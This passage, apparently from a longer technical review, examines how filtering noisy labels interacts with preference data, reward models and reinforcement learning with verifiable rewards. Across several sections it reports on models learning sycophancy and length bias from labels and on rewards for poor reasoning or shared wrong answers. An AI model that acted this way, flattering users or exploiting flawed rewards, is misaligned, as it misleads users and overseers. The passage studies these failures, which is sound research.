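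*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) goes further, keeping a label when two reward models agree with it and reversing it when they do not. In a check against human preferences, people agreed with 69 to 72 percent of the kept labels and 57 to 61 percent of the reversed ones, depending on which reward model did the filtering. The paper concludes that the pipeline corrects errors. The reversals did help on average, but about four in ten went against the human judgement. Two people often agree on only 60 to 70 percent of pairs, so many of the reversed pairs may have been contested. The paper's figures do not show whose preferences the reversals overruled.

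Agreement between criteria can serve as a filter too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, start from datasets whose labels each concern one criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness. They train a small reward model for each criterion and score every pair by

PD = −Σ (margins under the other criteria's reward models)

after scaling each margin to lie between −1 and 1. PD stands for preference divergence. Suppose an honesty label favours one response, and the models for three other criteria give it margins of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Its PD is −1.9, and the filter is likely to keep it. If the margins are −0.8, −0.5 and 0.2, the PD is 1.1 and the filter is likely to drop it. They report that training on the 30 percent of data with the lowest PD can beat training on everything.

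Nearly 30 percent of the samples in UltraFeedback contain an explicit conflict between preferences. The paper attributes these conflicts mainly to poor data quality, not to real trade-offs. Some surely are errors, but others reflect real trade-offs, because an honest answer is sometimes less helpful than a confident guess. These pairs show how people weigh one criterion against another, and a filter that favours agreement would remove them first. It would probably remove more of the labels from people who put caution ahead of helpfulness than from people who see no conflict.

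*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, acknowledges that minority preferences include both mistakes and differences in how people judge an image, and that "correct" and "wrong" can be hard to define. Its method is nevertheless designed to reduce the influence of minority labels and favour those closer to the general public's view. That may be a reasonable choice for a product with a single default style, but it involves deciding whom to serve as well as correcting errors.

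A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured what a preference filter removes from each group of annotators. The harm to minority groups is therefore an inference from the 80-to-20 example and the results on rare image classes. *Hidden Consensus* cites evidence that annotator demographics and the treatment of disagreement can change a trained model's behaviour, which makes the harm plausible but does not show how large it is.

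### When the groups are known

A developer who knows which group each label came from can filter within groups and avoid discarding a minority wholesale. Suppose that in the earlier example, 800 labels come from the majority group and 200 from the minority. Dropping the worst 20 percent within each group leaves 640 and 160, so the split stays at 80 to 20.

But ranking both groups with one shared reward model keeps the wrong minority labels. When someone who prefers long answers picks the short one by mistake, the label matches the majority view and has a loss of 0.22, while that person's correct labels have a loss of 1.61. If 10 of the 200 minority labels are mistakes, the filter keeps all 10 and discards 40 of the 190 correct ones. To rank the minority labels properly, the developer would need a separate reward model for that group, trained on far fewer labels.

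*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains such group models on the pairs that an ordinary filter would discard first. A global reward model scores each pair from a minority group. The method drops pairs on which the global model agrees with the group's label, since these reflect general preferences, and keeps those on which it disagrees. It then weights the remaining pairs and fine-tunes the reward model on them.

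This selection also concentrates the group's mistakes. Suppose a minority group gives 1,000 labels, its real preferences match the global model on 750 pairs and differ on 250, and 4 percent of its labels are mistakes. The method keeps 240 correct labels from the 250 pairs and 30 mistakes from the 750, so the share of wrong labels rises from 4 to 11 percent. Asking the same people to judge the kept pairs again would catch many of the mistakes, and they would relabel only 270 pairs instead of 1,000.

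## Errors that pass the filter because they are easy to learn

A filter that ranks examples by loss can discard correct labels that are hard to learn and keep wrong labels that are easy to learn. When many annotators make the same mistake for the same reason, usually called a systematic error, their wrong labels follow a pattern. A model can learn that pattern as early as any other. If it does, the wrong labels have low losses and pass the filter.

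Artificial noise can produce this failure. When experimenters relabeled 40 percent of each CIFAR-10 class as the next class, filtering by the area under the margin barely helped. Real mistakes follow less tidy patterns, so it matters whether they behave more like random errors or like these systematic ones.

### Label errors from the web

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, built datasets to compare real labelling errors with random ones. They started from Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) and Stanford Cars (196 classes). For each class, they collected pictures through Google image search and had three to five people check whether each label was right. This gave them about 67,000 images with wrong labels. They then made datasets in which these mislabelled images replaced between 0 and 80 percent of the originals. For comparison, they made a parallel set in which they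 randomly changed the same shares of labels.

MentorNet, one of the methods they tested, gives less weight to examples with high loss. The table shows the highest accuracy reached during training, averaged over the ten noise levels, first for ordinary training and then for MentorNet.

| Dataset | Random errors | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, new network | 58.3% → 61.8% | 64.9% → 65.1% |
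| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained network | 82.3% → 82.9% | 81.6% → 82.4% |
| Stanford Cars, new network | 53.8% → 56.8% | 77.7% → 78.9% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained network | 70.0% → 75.9% | 82.4% → 82.6% |

MentorNet improved accuracy by up to 5.9 points with random errors but by at most 1.2 with web errors. This is partly because web errors usually did less harm, leaving less accuracy to recover. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that web errors are harder to overcome, and that methods that succeed on random errors may not succeed on web errors.

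Jiang and colleagues also found signs that web errors change the order of learning. With random errors, accuracy on new images peaked early and then fell, as Arpit and colleagues had found. With web errors the fall was much smaller, and close to zero on Stanford Cars. Jiang and colleagues infer that networks may not learn general patterns first when the errors come from the web, which would remove the basis for the small-loss criterion. But overall accuracy doesn't show which labels had low losses, and it would also hold steady if memorising these errors did little damage, which is plausible because wrongly labelled web images tend to resemble correctly labelled ones.

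### A filter that prefers the longer answer

Response length is an easy pattern to learn in preference data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. In 800 of them, the longer answer is better and is labeled as chosen. In the other 200, the shorter answer is better, but annotators impressed by length marked the longer one as chosen in 120 of them. Overall, 88 percent of the dataset's labels are correct.

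Suppose a reward model has learned only to prefer longer answers. Since 920 of the 1,000 labels favour the longer answer, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.92 in every pair.

| Better answer | Chosen answer | Pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Longer | 800 | 0.08 |
| Shorter | Longer (wrong) | 120 | 0.08 |
| Shorter | Shorter | 80 | 2.53 |

A developer who drops the 8 percent of pairs with the highest loss removes all 80 correct exceptions and keeps all 120 errors. The share of correct labels falls only from 88 to 87 percent, but coverage of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better falls to zero. Every remaining label favours the longer answer, so a new reward model trained on this data has no evidence that a shorter answer can be better.

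A more capable reward model would have the same problem. Suppose it could recognise the 200 pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Sixty percent of their labels favour the longer answer, so the model would learn to predict a 0.6 probability that the longer answer is preferred. The wrong labels would have a loss of 0.51 and the correct ones a loss of 0.92, so the filter would still drop the correct ones first.

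If only 80 of the 200 labels were wrong, a more capable model would help. A model that could identify these pairs would give the wrong labels a higher loss (0.92) than the correct ones (0.51), as the filter requires. A model that used only length would reverse the order, giving the wrong labels a loss of 0.13 and the correct ones 2.12. A developer can therefore fix some systematic errors by filtering with a better model, but when most of the labels on a kind of pair are wrong, only new labels or outside information will help.

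### Length bias in reward models

Real reward models rely on length, and their training losses show it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack infers preferences from upvotes on StackExchange. RLCD contains dialogues for which a language model was instructed to write one good and one bad response. The last column shows the correlation between length and score among eight responses to the same prompt.

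| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer response won | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The labels favoured longer responses only slightly, especially in WebGPT, yet the reward models favoured them strongly. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues trained each model for five epochs and averaged each pair's margin over the last four epochs. They then grouped the pairs by average margin and checked how often the longer response was chosen in each group.

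The share of pairs in which the chosen response was longer rose steadily with the margin. The chosen response was usually longer in pairs with large positive margins and shorter in pairs with strongly negative margins, where the model scored the rejected response well above the chosen one. Most pairs had margins near zero, which suggests that the models learned little from them and that a small number of easy, length-biased pairs had a large influence.

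A small-loss filter first drops the pairs with strongly negative margins. On these datasets, it would mostly remove pairs in which the annotators preferred the shorter answer, as in the example. However, Singhal and colleagues did not run such a filter, and nobody knows how many of those labels were correct.

They tried the reverse, training on about half of the pairs, which they describe as the low-confidence ones. The thresholds they print do not match this description, so the exact selection is uncertain. On Stack, the correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy on held-out labels fell from 70 to 59.5 percent. They also balanced the datasets by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation but reduced accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above guessing. The reward model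 had evidently learned very little from that dataset apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the labels no longer favoured longer responses.

The bias carries over to language models. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scores an answer only by how close it is to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting language model won 56 percent of comparisons with its starting point, against 58 percent with the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64 and 63 percent. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour longer answers themselves.

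Not every kind of preference favors longer responses. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data gave them slightly lower scores, probably because a short refusal is often the safest reply.

A preference for length is also not always a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. To call a label wrong, a researcher needs a standard other than the preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) has one for medical questions, because its responses are also rated for accuracy and harmlessness. The preferred responses were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the ratings that matter for safety. In that setting at least, some of the preference for length counts as error if the goal is safe answers.

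### Agreement with the user

Preference labels may also favor sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes each pair in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as which response is more truthful, and uses them to predict people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. People also favored truthful responses.

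But agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. They had a language model rate how far each response endorsed the user's position, then compared the chosen responses with the rejected ones. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment collects judgements from annotators in five countries.

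| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Equal | Chosen response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and much of it is a preference for agreeing with claims that deserve agreement. On valid factual claims, the gap between the first and last columns was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. Annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the response that agreed less with these invalid claims. Some of these groups may contain little more than 100 pairs, so sampling error alone could move a gap by about 14 points in either direction.

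They conclude that when a dataset contains many valid claims, its labels can be right to favour agreement and still teach a model to associate agreement in general with a high reward. The pairs that correctly favour agreement have the same effect as the 800 correct pairs in the length example. Once the model has learned the association, a label that favours agreeing with a false claim has a low loss, and a label that favours correcting it has a high loss.

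A reward model can learn a strong preference from a weak one in the labels. In WebGPT, the longer response was preferred only 55.7 percent of the time, but this was enough to produce a correlation of 0.72 between length and reward. The preference for agreement is stronger in the labels of both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where the chosen response agreed more in 59 percent of the cases in which the two responses differed in agreement. Whether reward models exaggerate this preference in the same way depends on how easily they can detect agreement, and length is surely easier to detect than the endorsement of a false belief.

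Language models that act as judges can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small language model by reinforcement learning with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A developer who tells a judge to reward supportive answers and then uses it to clean a dataset could remove correct labels that favoured an answer correcting the user.

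### Does filtering make a bias worse?

This evidence shows that preference labels have biases and that reward models learn them. It does not show that filtering makes the trained model more biased, since training on all the data also teaches the bias. There is less evidence on filtering itself, and the results are mixed.

The most suggestive result comes from Selective DPO. When Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B, the method's gain on AlpacaEval 2 disappeared after correction for length, as we would expect if the filter had removed pairs in which the shorter answer won. But Selective DPO also trains on the pairs in order of difficulty, so the filter may not be the cause. Neither Pang and colleagues nor the method's developers measured whether the dropped pairs were the ones in which the shorter answer had won.

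Zhang and colleagues, who select pairs by how well the label fits several criteria at once, treat length as a serious risk. They warn that any length bias in the small reward models that score the pairs would spread to the selection. Two of the alternative selection strategies that they examined did strongly favour pairs with a longer chosen response. They respond in two ways. They balance the training data of the reward models so that it contains more pairs in which the shorter response won, and they subtract a penalty proportional to the difference in length:

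adjusted margin = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − ρ · (length of chosen − length of rejected)

ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The same adjusted margin appears in the training loss and in the final score, so a flexible enough reward model could learn to score long responses high enough to cancel the penalty. The balancing is therefore probably the more reliable protection.

By contrast, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) found in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* that keeping the pairs with the largest estimated benefit for a small, trusted dataset shifted the selection towards shorter chosen responses. Qi and colleagues, who keep the pairs with the smallest DPO margins, checked whether their gains came from length alone. Selecting the longest tenth of the pairs in Skywork-Reward gave much worse results than selecting by margin. Length alone therefore does not explain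 the gains, but their method could still have a length bias.

None of these experiments counted how many systematic errors a filter kept, because that requires a dataset with realistic errors and a known true label for every pair. Most tests swap labels at random, and filters handle random errors best. SelectiveRM, a filter based on optimal transport, assumes that correct labels are more consistent with the labels of similar responses than wrong labels are. Pan and colleagues, who developed it, acknowledge that an adversary could break this assumption by making wrong labels imitate the patterns of correct ones. Annotators who share a bias can do the same by accident.

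### Confirmation bias

A bias can grow when a model repeatedly filters its own training data, because the model rejects more and more of the labels that could have corrected the bias. Researchers call this confirmation bias, and it is why the two networks in Co-teaching exchange their selections. In the length example, the first reward model gives the longer answer a probability of 0.92 and drops the 80 exceptions. A second model trained on the remaining pairs can push that probability towards 1, and any new pair in which the shorter answer wins will then look like an obvious error.

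In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues tested this danger by having a single reward model filter each batch by its own loss, which they call self-review. Trained on HH-RLHF, the model reached 71.2 percent accuracy on RewardBench with the original labels, 70.4 percent with 20 percent of the labels swapped, and 67.6 percent with 40 percent swapped.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the low scores for self-review as confirming the bias. How much harm it did depends on the order in which the self-reviewing model saw the pairs, which their description doesn't specify. If the pairs were in order of margin, as in their main method, adding the filter reduced accuracy by 2.2 to 3.9 points. If the order was random, the filter raised accuracy by 3.1 to 4.7 points over ordinary training, so self-review helped, but less than using a second model. In either case, exchanging selections between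 two models scored at least 3.7 points higher than self-review.

DivideMix gained much less from the same exchange on images, at most 2.2 points. The difference may be because a reward model trains for only one or two epochs and starts filtering immediately, while it is still inaccurate. The reward-model experiment supports using a second model, but it doesn't show that the second model catches systematic errors, because the swaps were random and benchmark accuracy doesn't reveal which pairs each model kept.

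### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second model can catch an error only if it does not make the same one. Two reward models with different starting weights make different random mistakes. But if both train on the 1,000 pairs in the length example, both will learn to prefer length and reject the same 80 exceptions, so exchanging selections will change nothing.

The same applies to a committee. Suppose five judges each pick the wrong response in 20 percent of pairs, and the majority decides.

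| How the errors arise | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Every judge errs independently | 5.8% of pairs |
| All five err on the same 15% of pairs, and independently on the rest | 15.2% |
| All five always err on the same pairs | 20% |

In the middle row, three quarters of each judge's errors come from a shared bias. Voting eliminates nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones. Voting also makes the shared errors more dangerous, because all the judges agree on them, and a developer who removes a label only when every judge rejects it would treat that agreement as strong evidence.

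The filtering literature has few direct measurements of how much reward models' errors overlap, but several results suggest that assuming independent errors is too optimistic. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three unrelated sources of labels, and all three models preferred longer answers, so different training data doesn't guarantee different mistakes. A larger model doesn't guarantee them either, since moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues gained only about 2 points on RewardBench by combining two independently trained reward models.

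They also paired models from different families, which should make the models' errors less alike. Among models with 3 billion parameters, two Llama models scored 77.6 percent, two Qwen models 77.2 percent, and one of each 78.8 percent. Among larger models, two Llama models scored 81.2 percent, two Qwen models 86.2 percent, and one of each 85.1 percent. At both sizes, the mixed pair scored 1.4 points above the average of the two matched pairs. The gain may be small because both models still learned from the same labels, and a mistake in the labels reaches every model trained on them.

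A developer who wants independent judges should therefore look for ones whose labels come from other sources, such as experts, tests or reference answers. A public reward model trained on different data may also help, but many public datasets come from crowdworkers or language models with similar habits.

### When the supervisor is weak

Systematic errors become more likely when a task is too difficult for the people who judge it. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) simulated this by having a small language model supervise a larger one. The small model wrote example answers, and a second version of it compared pairs of answers from the larger model. The tasks were school mathematics problems, database queries and instructions that included some unsafe requests. Since these tasks have reference answers,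 the team could check the results.

The larger model first learned to imitate the small model's answers. It became more accurate than the small model, but fell well short of the accuracy it reached when trained on correct examples. Several rounds of DPO on the small model's comparisons then improved it little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. When Ye and colleagues repeated the DPO training on the mathematics problems with comparisons that always favoured the better answer, the model improved, even though it had started from the same flawed imitation. The unreliable comparisons were therefore a large part of the problem.

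They attribute the failure to overoptimization, in which a model learns the flaws in its feedback along with what the feedback was meant to teach. A strong penalty β limits this by keeping the model close to its starting point, but it also prevents the large changes the model needs to unlearn the errors it has imitated. A weak penalty worked well when the comparisons were reliable, but when they were unreliable, DPO improved the model only within a narrow range of penalties.

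Ye and colleagues argue that errors in this setting tend to be systematic, because they come from faulty reasoning or social biases, and that filters and other methods designed for random swaps may not handle them. They show that preference training can fail under weak supervision, but they did not test whether a filter would have prevented the failure or compare systematic errors with the same number of random ones.

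Their remedy uses the same comparisons in a different way. Iterative label refinement works as follows:

1. Train the model to imitate the available example answers.
2. Have it write an alternative to each example answer.
3. Ask the unreliable supervisor which of the two is better, and replace the example if the alternative wins.
4. Train a new model on the revised examples, and repeat.

This improved the model more than DPO did in all four simulated settings and in a test where people wrote and compared answers under time pressure.

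The method can work even with a poor judge. Suppose that 40 percent of the original answers are correct, 50 percent of the model's alternatives are correct, and the two are independent. Both answers are then correct in 20 percent of cases, and exactly one is correct in 50 percent. A judge that picks the correct answer in 70 percent of those one-correct cases raises the share of correct examples from 40 to 55 percent. Even a judge that picks at random raises it to 45 percent, because the alternatives are better on average. The judge lowers the share only if it picks the correct answer in less than 40 percent of those cases.

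If the judge favors confident answers and the model has learned to sound confident when it is wrong, this shared bias may make the correct answer lose most of the comparisons that matter. Ye and colleagues used small models both to write the examples and to judge the alternatives, so the writing and judging errors were probably related, yet refinement still helped. Refinement avoids optimizing the model directly against the judge's preferences, but it cannot detect an error that the judge and the model share.

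## Filtering rewards and prompts during reinforcement learning

To filter preference data, developers assess existing labels. During reinforcement learning, they instead discard some of the model's sampled answers, or every answer to certain prompts.

### Policy Filtration

In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) try to drop the answers with the least trustworthy rewards. They sampled ten answers to each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, scored them with a reward model and ran tests to see which were correct. They then grouped answers with similar rewards and repeated the process ten times. The share of correct answers was stable in groups with high or low rewards but varied more in groups with moderate ones.

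A perfect reward model would show some of this pattern too. Among 50 answers, the share that is correct has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points if each answer has a 50 percent chance of being correct, and 3 points if each has a 95 percent chance. A moderate reward may therefore reflect the reward model's uncertainty rather than an error.

For each prompt, Policy Filtration samples several answers, ranks them by reward and keeps some according to their rank. Zhang and colleagues tested three main rules:

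- Best only: keep the top answer.
- Best and random: keep the top answer half the time and a random other answer the rest of the time.
- Best and worst: keep the top or the bottom answer with equal probability.

To choose a rule before the compute-intensive training starts, they use R² to measure how well rewards predict true scores among the answers each rule keeps. R² was 0.886 without a filter, 0.454 for best only, 0.922 for best and random, and 0.952 for best and worst. R² depends on how widely the true scores vary as well as on how accurate the rewards are. Top answers have similar true scores, so even small reward errors are large relative to the differences between those scores. Keeping both extremes widens the range and raises R², even if each reward is as inaccurate as before.

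The next table shows the share of programming problems solved after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The LeetCode set contains 160 contest problems.

| Answers used for training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 78.1% | 73.8% | 25.2% |
| Several per prompt, no filter | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| Best only | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |
| Best and random | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
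| Best and worst | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |

The paper's headline gains of 7.9, 0.7 and 10.0 percent match relative improvements over other methods. Best-and-random filtering scored 2.7, 0.9 and 3.2 percentage points higher than PPO trained on several unfiltered answers. On HumanEval and LeetCode, the difference is four or five problems each. Zhang and colleagues used each method's best score from five epochs.

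Keeping only the best answers works when a model imitates them, but it failed in reinforcement learning, which also needs bad answers for contrast. R² predicted this failure but was less useful for choosing among the better rules. In a second comparison, the "best and random" rule had the highest HumanEval score, even though the paper gives it an R² of 0.841, lower than the R² for training without a filter.

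On two sets of Chinese school mathematics problems, best and random raised accuracy from 84.1 to 86.2 percent and from 92.3 to 95.1 percent. It also helped when a program checked answers against the reference answers, with gains of 1.7 and 0.4 points. Such a check makes few errors, so removing wrong rewards probably does not explain the whole gain. The baseline was standard PPO, so sampling several answers may account for part of the gain. When one model was trained on eight kinds of task, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +2.3 points, with no improvement on code.

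A confident reward can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues show a correct program that received a low reward, apparently because it packs several steps into one line, and an incorrect program that mixes two valid approaches and received a high reward. If these were the worst and best answers to a prompt, the best-and-worst rule would keep both, and each would push the model in the wrong direction.

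### Groups with equal rewards

Most filters for verifiable rewards depend on how group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works. For each prompt, the model samples a group of G answers, and a check gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With eight answers, the advantages are:

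| Answers that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers have the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the reward part of the gradient. (A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point can still have an effect.)

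This happens often on difficult prompts. If the pass rate is p, a group of G answers all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. At a pass rate of 5 percent, eight answers all fail 66 percent of the time, and sixteen all fail 44 percent of the time. Easy prompts have the same problem, since at a pass rate of 95 percent, eight answers all pass 66 percent of the time.

### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposes dynamic sampling, which drops every group in which all answers pass or all fail. It keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed results.

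Dropping a group whose gradient is already zero changes which prompts fill the batch. Suppose the model generates eight answers per prompt, and half of the prompts have a pass rate of 5 percent while the other half have a pass rate of 50 percent. An ordinary batch of 100 prompts has about 50 of each kind, but only about 17 of the difficult prompts and nearly all of the easier ones get both correct and incorrect answers. Dynamic sampling would go through about 150 prompts to collect 100 of these mixed groups, of which about 25 would come from difficult prompts.

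The share of difficult prompts in the batch therefore falls from 50 to 25 percent. But difficult prompts make up about 25 percent of the groups that produce a gradient with or without the filter. The filter's main benefit is a larger and less noisy update, though it requires more sampling.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for biasing training towards prompts of medium difficulty. The example shows that GRPO with a fixed group size already has this bias, and that dynamic sampling does not correct it. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of answers it samples for each prompt, so that difficult prompts get more chances to pass. If a prompt has a pass rate of 5 percent, all 64 answers in a sample of that size would fail only 4 percent of the time.

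When the *DAPO* team added dynamic sampling after all their other changes, Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 percent. The gain might be different without those other changes. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling did not improve accuracy with groups of eight. It suggests that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones, but DAPO's rule can't do this because it keeps or drops a whole group.

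### Filtering prompts by pass rate

A prompt that dynamic sampling drops can return later in training. Many developers also filter prompts permanently before training starts. They sample several answers to each prompt and remove the prompts that the model always or never solves. For instance, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* and kept prompts with between 1 and 15 correct answers.

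Selecting prompts by difficulty can help considerably. In *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), a model trained to write code in a less common programming language solved 52.2 percent of test problems after GRPO on random prompts. Selecting prompts by difficulty raised that by 16.4 percentage points.

A prompt that the model never solves may be too difficult, or its reference answer may be wrong. Noisy-label sample selection has the same problem of separating hard examples from mislabelled ones. Suppose a dataset includes 300 hard problems with correct references, each with a pass rate of 5 percent, and 100 problems with wrong references that the model never gives. If the filter drops every prompt with no correct answer in 16 samples, it removes all 100 problems with wrong references and about 132 of the hard problems. With a stronger model that solves each hard problem 30 percent of the time, the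 filter drops only about one of them.

The French company Mistral used a stronger model for this reason. *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning model, describes the filtering of its mathematics problems:

1. Mistral Large 2, an existing model, answered each problem 16 times. The developers removed problems that it never solved or solved very often.
2. They trained a model with 24 billion parameters on the remaining problems by reinforcement learning.
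3. This stronger model answered every problem in the original dataset 16 times. The developers removed the easiest problems and those it still never solved.
4. They also removed problems on which most samples gave the same answer and that answer differed from the reference.

Only 38,000 of the 501,000 problems remained after filtering. The developers argue that a single pass with the weaker model would have discarded many difficult but valid problems. *Magistral* doesn't break down the removals by reason or compare training with and without the second pass, so it is unclear how much the second pass helped.

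A faulty check can also make a valid problem look unsolvable. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were correct, and most of the wrong rejections came from differences in language, format or notation. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers, given the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers, accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them. If a checker rejects "1/2" because the reference is "0.5", every correct answer to that problem may fail, and a pass-rate filter would then remove the problem.

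### When the majority contradicts the reference

Mistral's fourth step assumes that when most samples agree on an answer, that answer is more likely to be right than the reference. The step can catch wrong references on problems the model can solve. But if the model makes the same mistake in most samples, the step removes a valid problem on which the model needs correction.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 problems have wrong reference answers, most samples agree on one answer to each problem, and a filter removes every problem where this majority answer differs from the reference. If the majority answer is right on 90 percent of problems and never matches a wrong reference, the filter removes all 100 problems with wrong references and 90 of the 900 with correct ones, so nearly half of the removed problems are valid. If the majority answer is right on only 75 percent of problems, the filter removes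 225 valid problems along with the 100 bad ones.

The majority answer is often wrong on difficult problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which it was wrong on 25.85 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and on 73.33 percent of those in AIME 2024. Mistral's rule should make fewer mistakes if those figures include cases where fewer than half of the samples gave the most common answer.

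The rule also misses a wrong reference when most of the model's samples make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. If 10 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer as the reference, the pass rate is 62.5 percent, so the problem looks valid and moderately difficult, and it passes every step of the filter.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing a reference answer with the majority answer only if the share of samples giving the majority answer has been rising over training and that answer has been the majority answer most often so far. In a test with half of the references wrong, more than 90 percent of the majority answers that met both conditions were correct, compared with less than 70 percent of the others. Dropping either condition lowered the accuracy of the selected answers by about 20 percentage points.

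Replacing a reference answer with a wrong majority answer does more harm than removing the problem, because training then rewards the model's own mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, for an idealised case, that rewarding the majority answer drives the model towards whichever answer was most likely at the start, right or wrong, which is a form of confirmation bias.

The harm from rewarding majority answers can take a while to appear. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37 percent of majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92 percent of the rewards were right. If 5 of 16 samples agree on a wrong answer and the other 11 give various other wrong answers, the check correctly rejects those 11, but it still rewards the shared error, which becomes more common. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority answers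 as the only reference, the model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

### Training on the hardest prompts

Pass-rate filters remove prompts at both extremes, but experiments disagree about the difficult end. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, ranked prompts by how often a model solved them before training. They then trained with GRPO on the easiest tenth, the middle tenth, the hardest tenth or a random tenth. The tasks were the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

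| Task and model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Swapped objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Swapped objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Swapped objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Training on the hardest tenth of prompts worked best in every case. Pikus and colleagues attribute this to hard prompts producing more groups with mixed results. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34.1 percent of training steps had mixed results with the hardest prompts, compared with 3.7 percent with the easiest, which the model soon solved every time.

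On GSM8K, however, the hardest prompts beat random ones by only 1 to 5 points. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, so it must have started at 61 percent or lower, which is poor for a model of its size on school arithmetic. Part of the gain may come from learning how to present the answer. The paper also reports better results on a harder competition, but that test has 15 questions, and the trained model answered only one more correctly than the untrained model.

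*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with two Qwen2.5-Math models. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) It grouped problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts. Problems of medium difficulty gave the largest gains, and problems the model never solved gave the smallest. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset.

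The paper also reports training models on one problem at a time. Some of the hardest problems improved the model, while others left it worse than before training. In several harmful cases, the model had received rewards for poor reasoning. On one geometry problem, it output "40", the correct answer, without any working.

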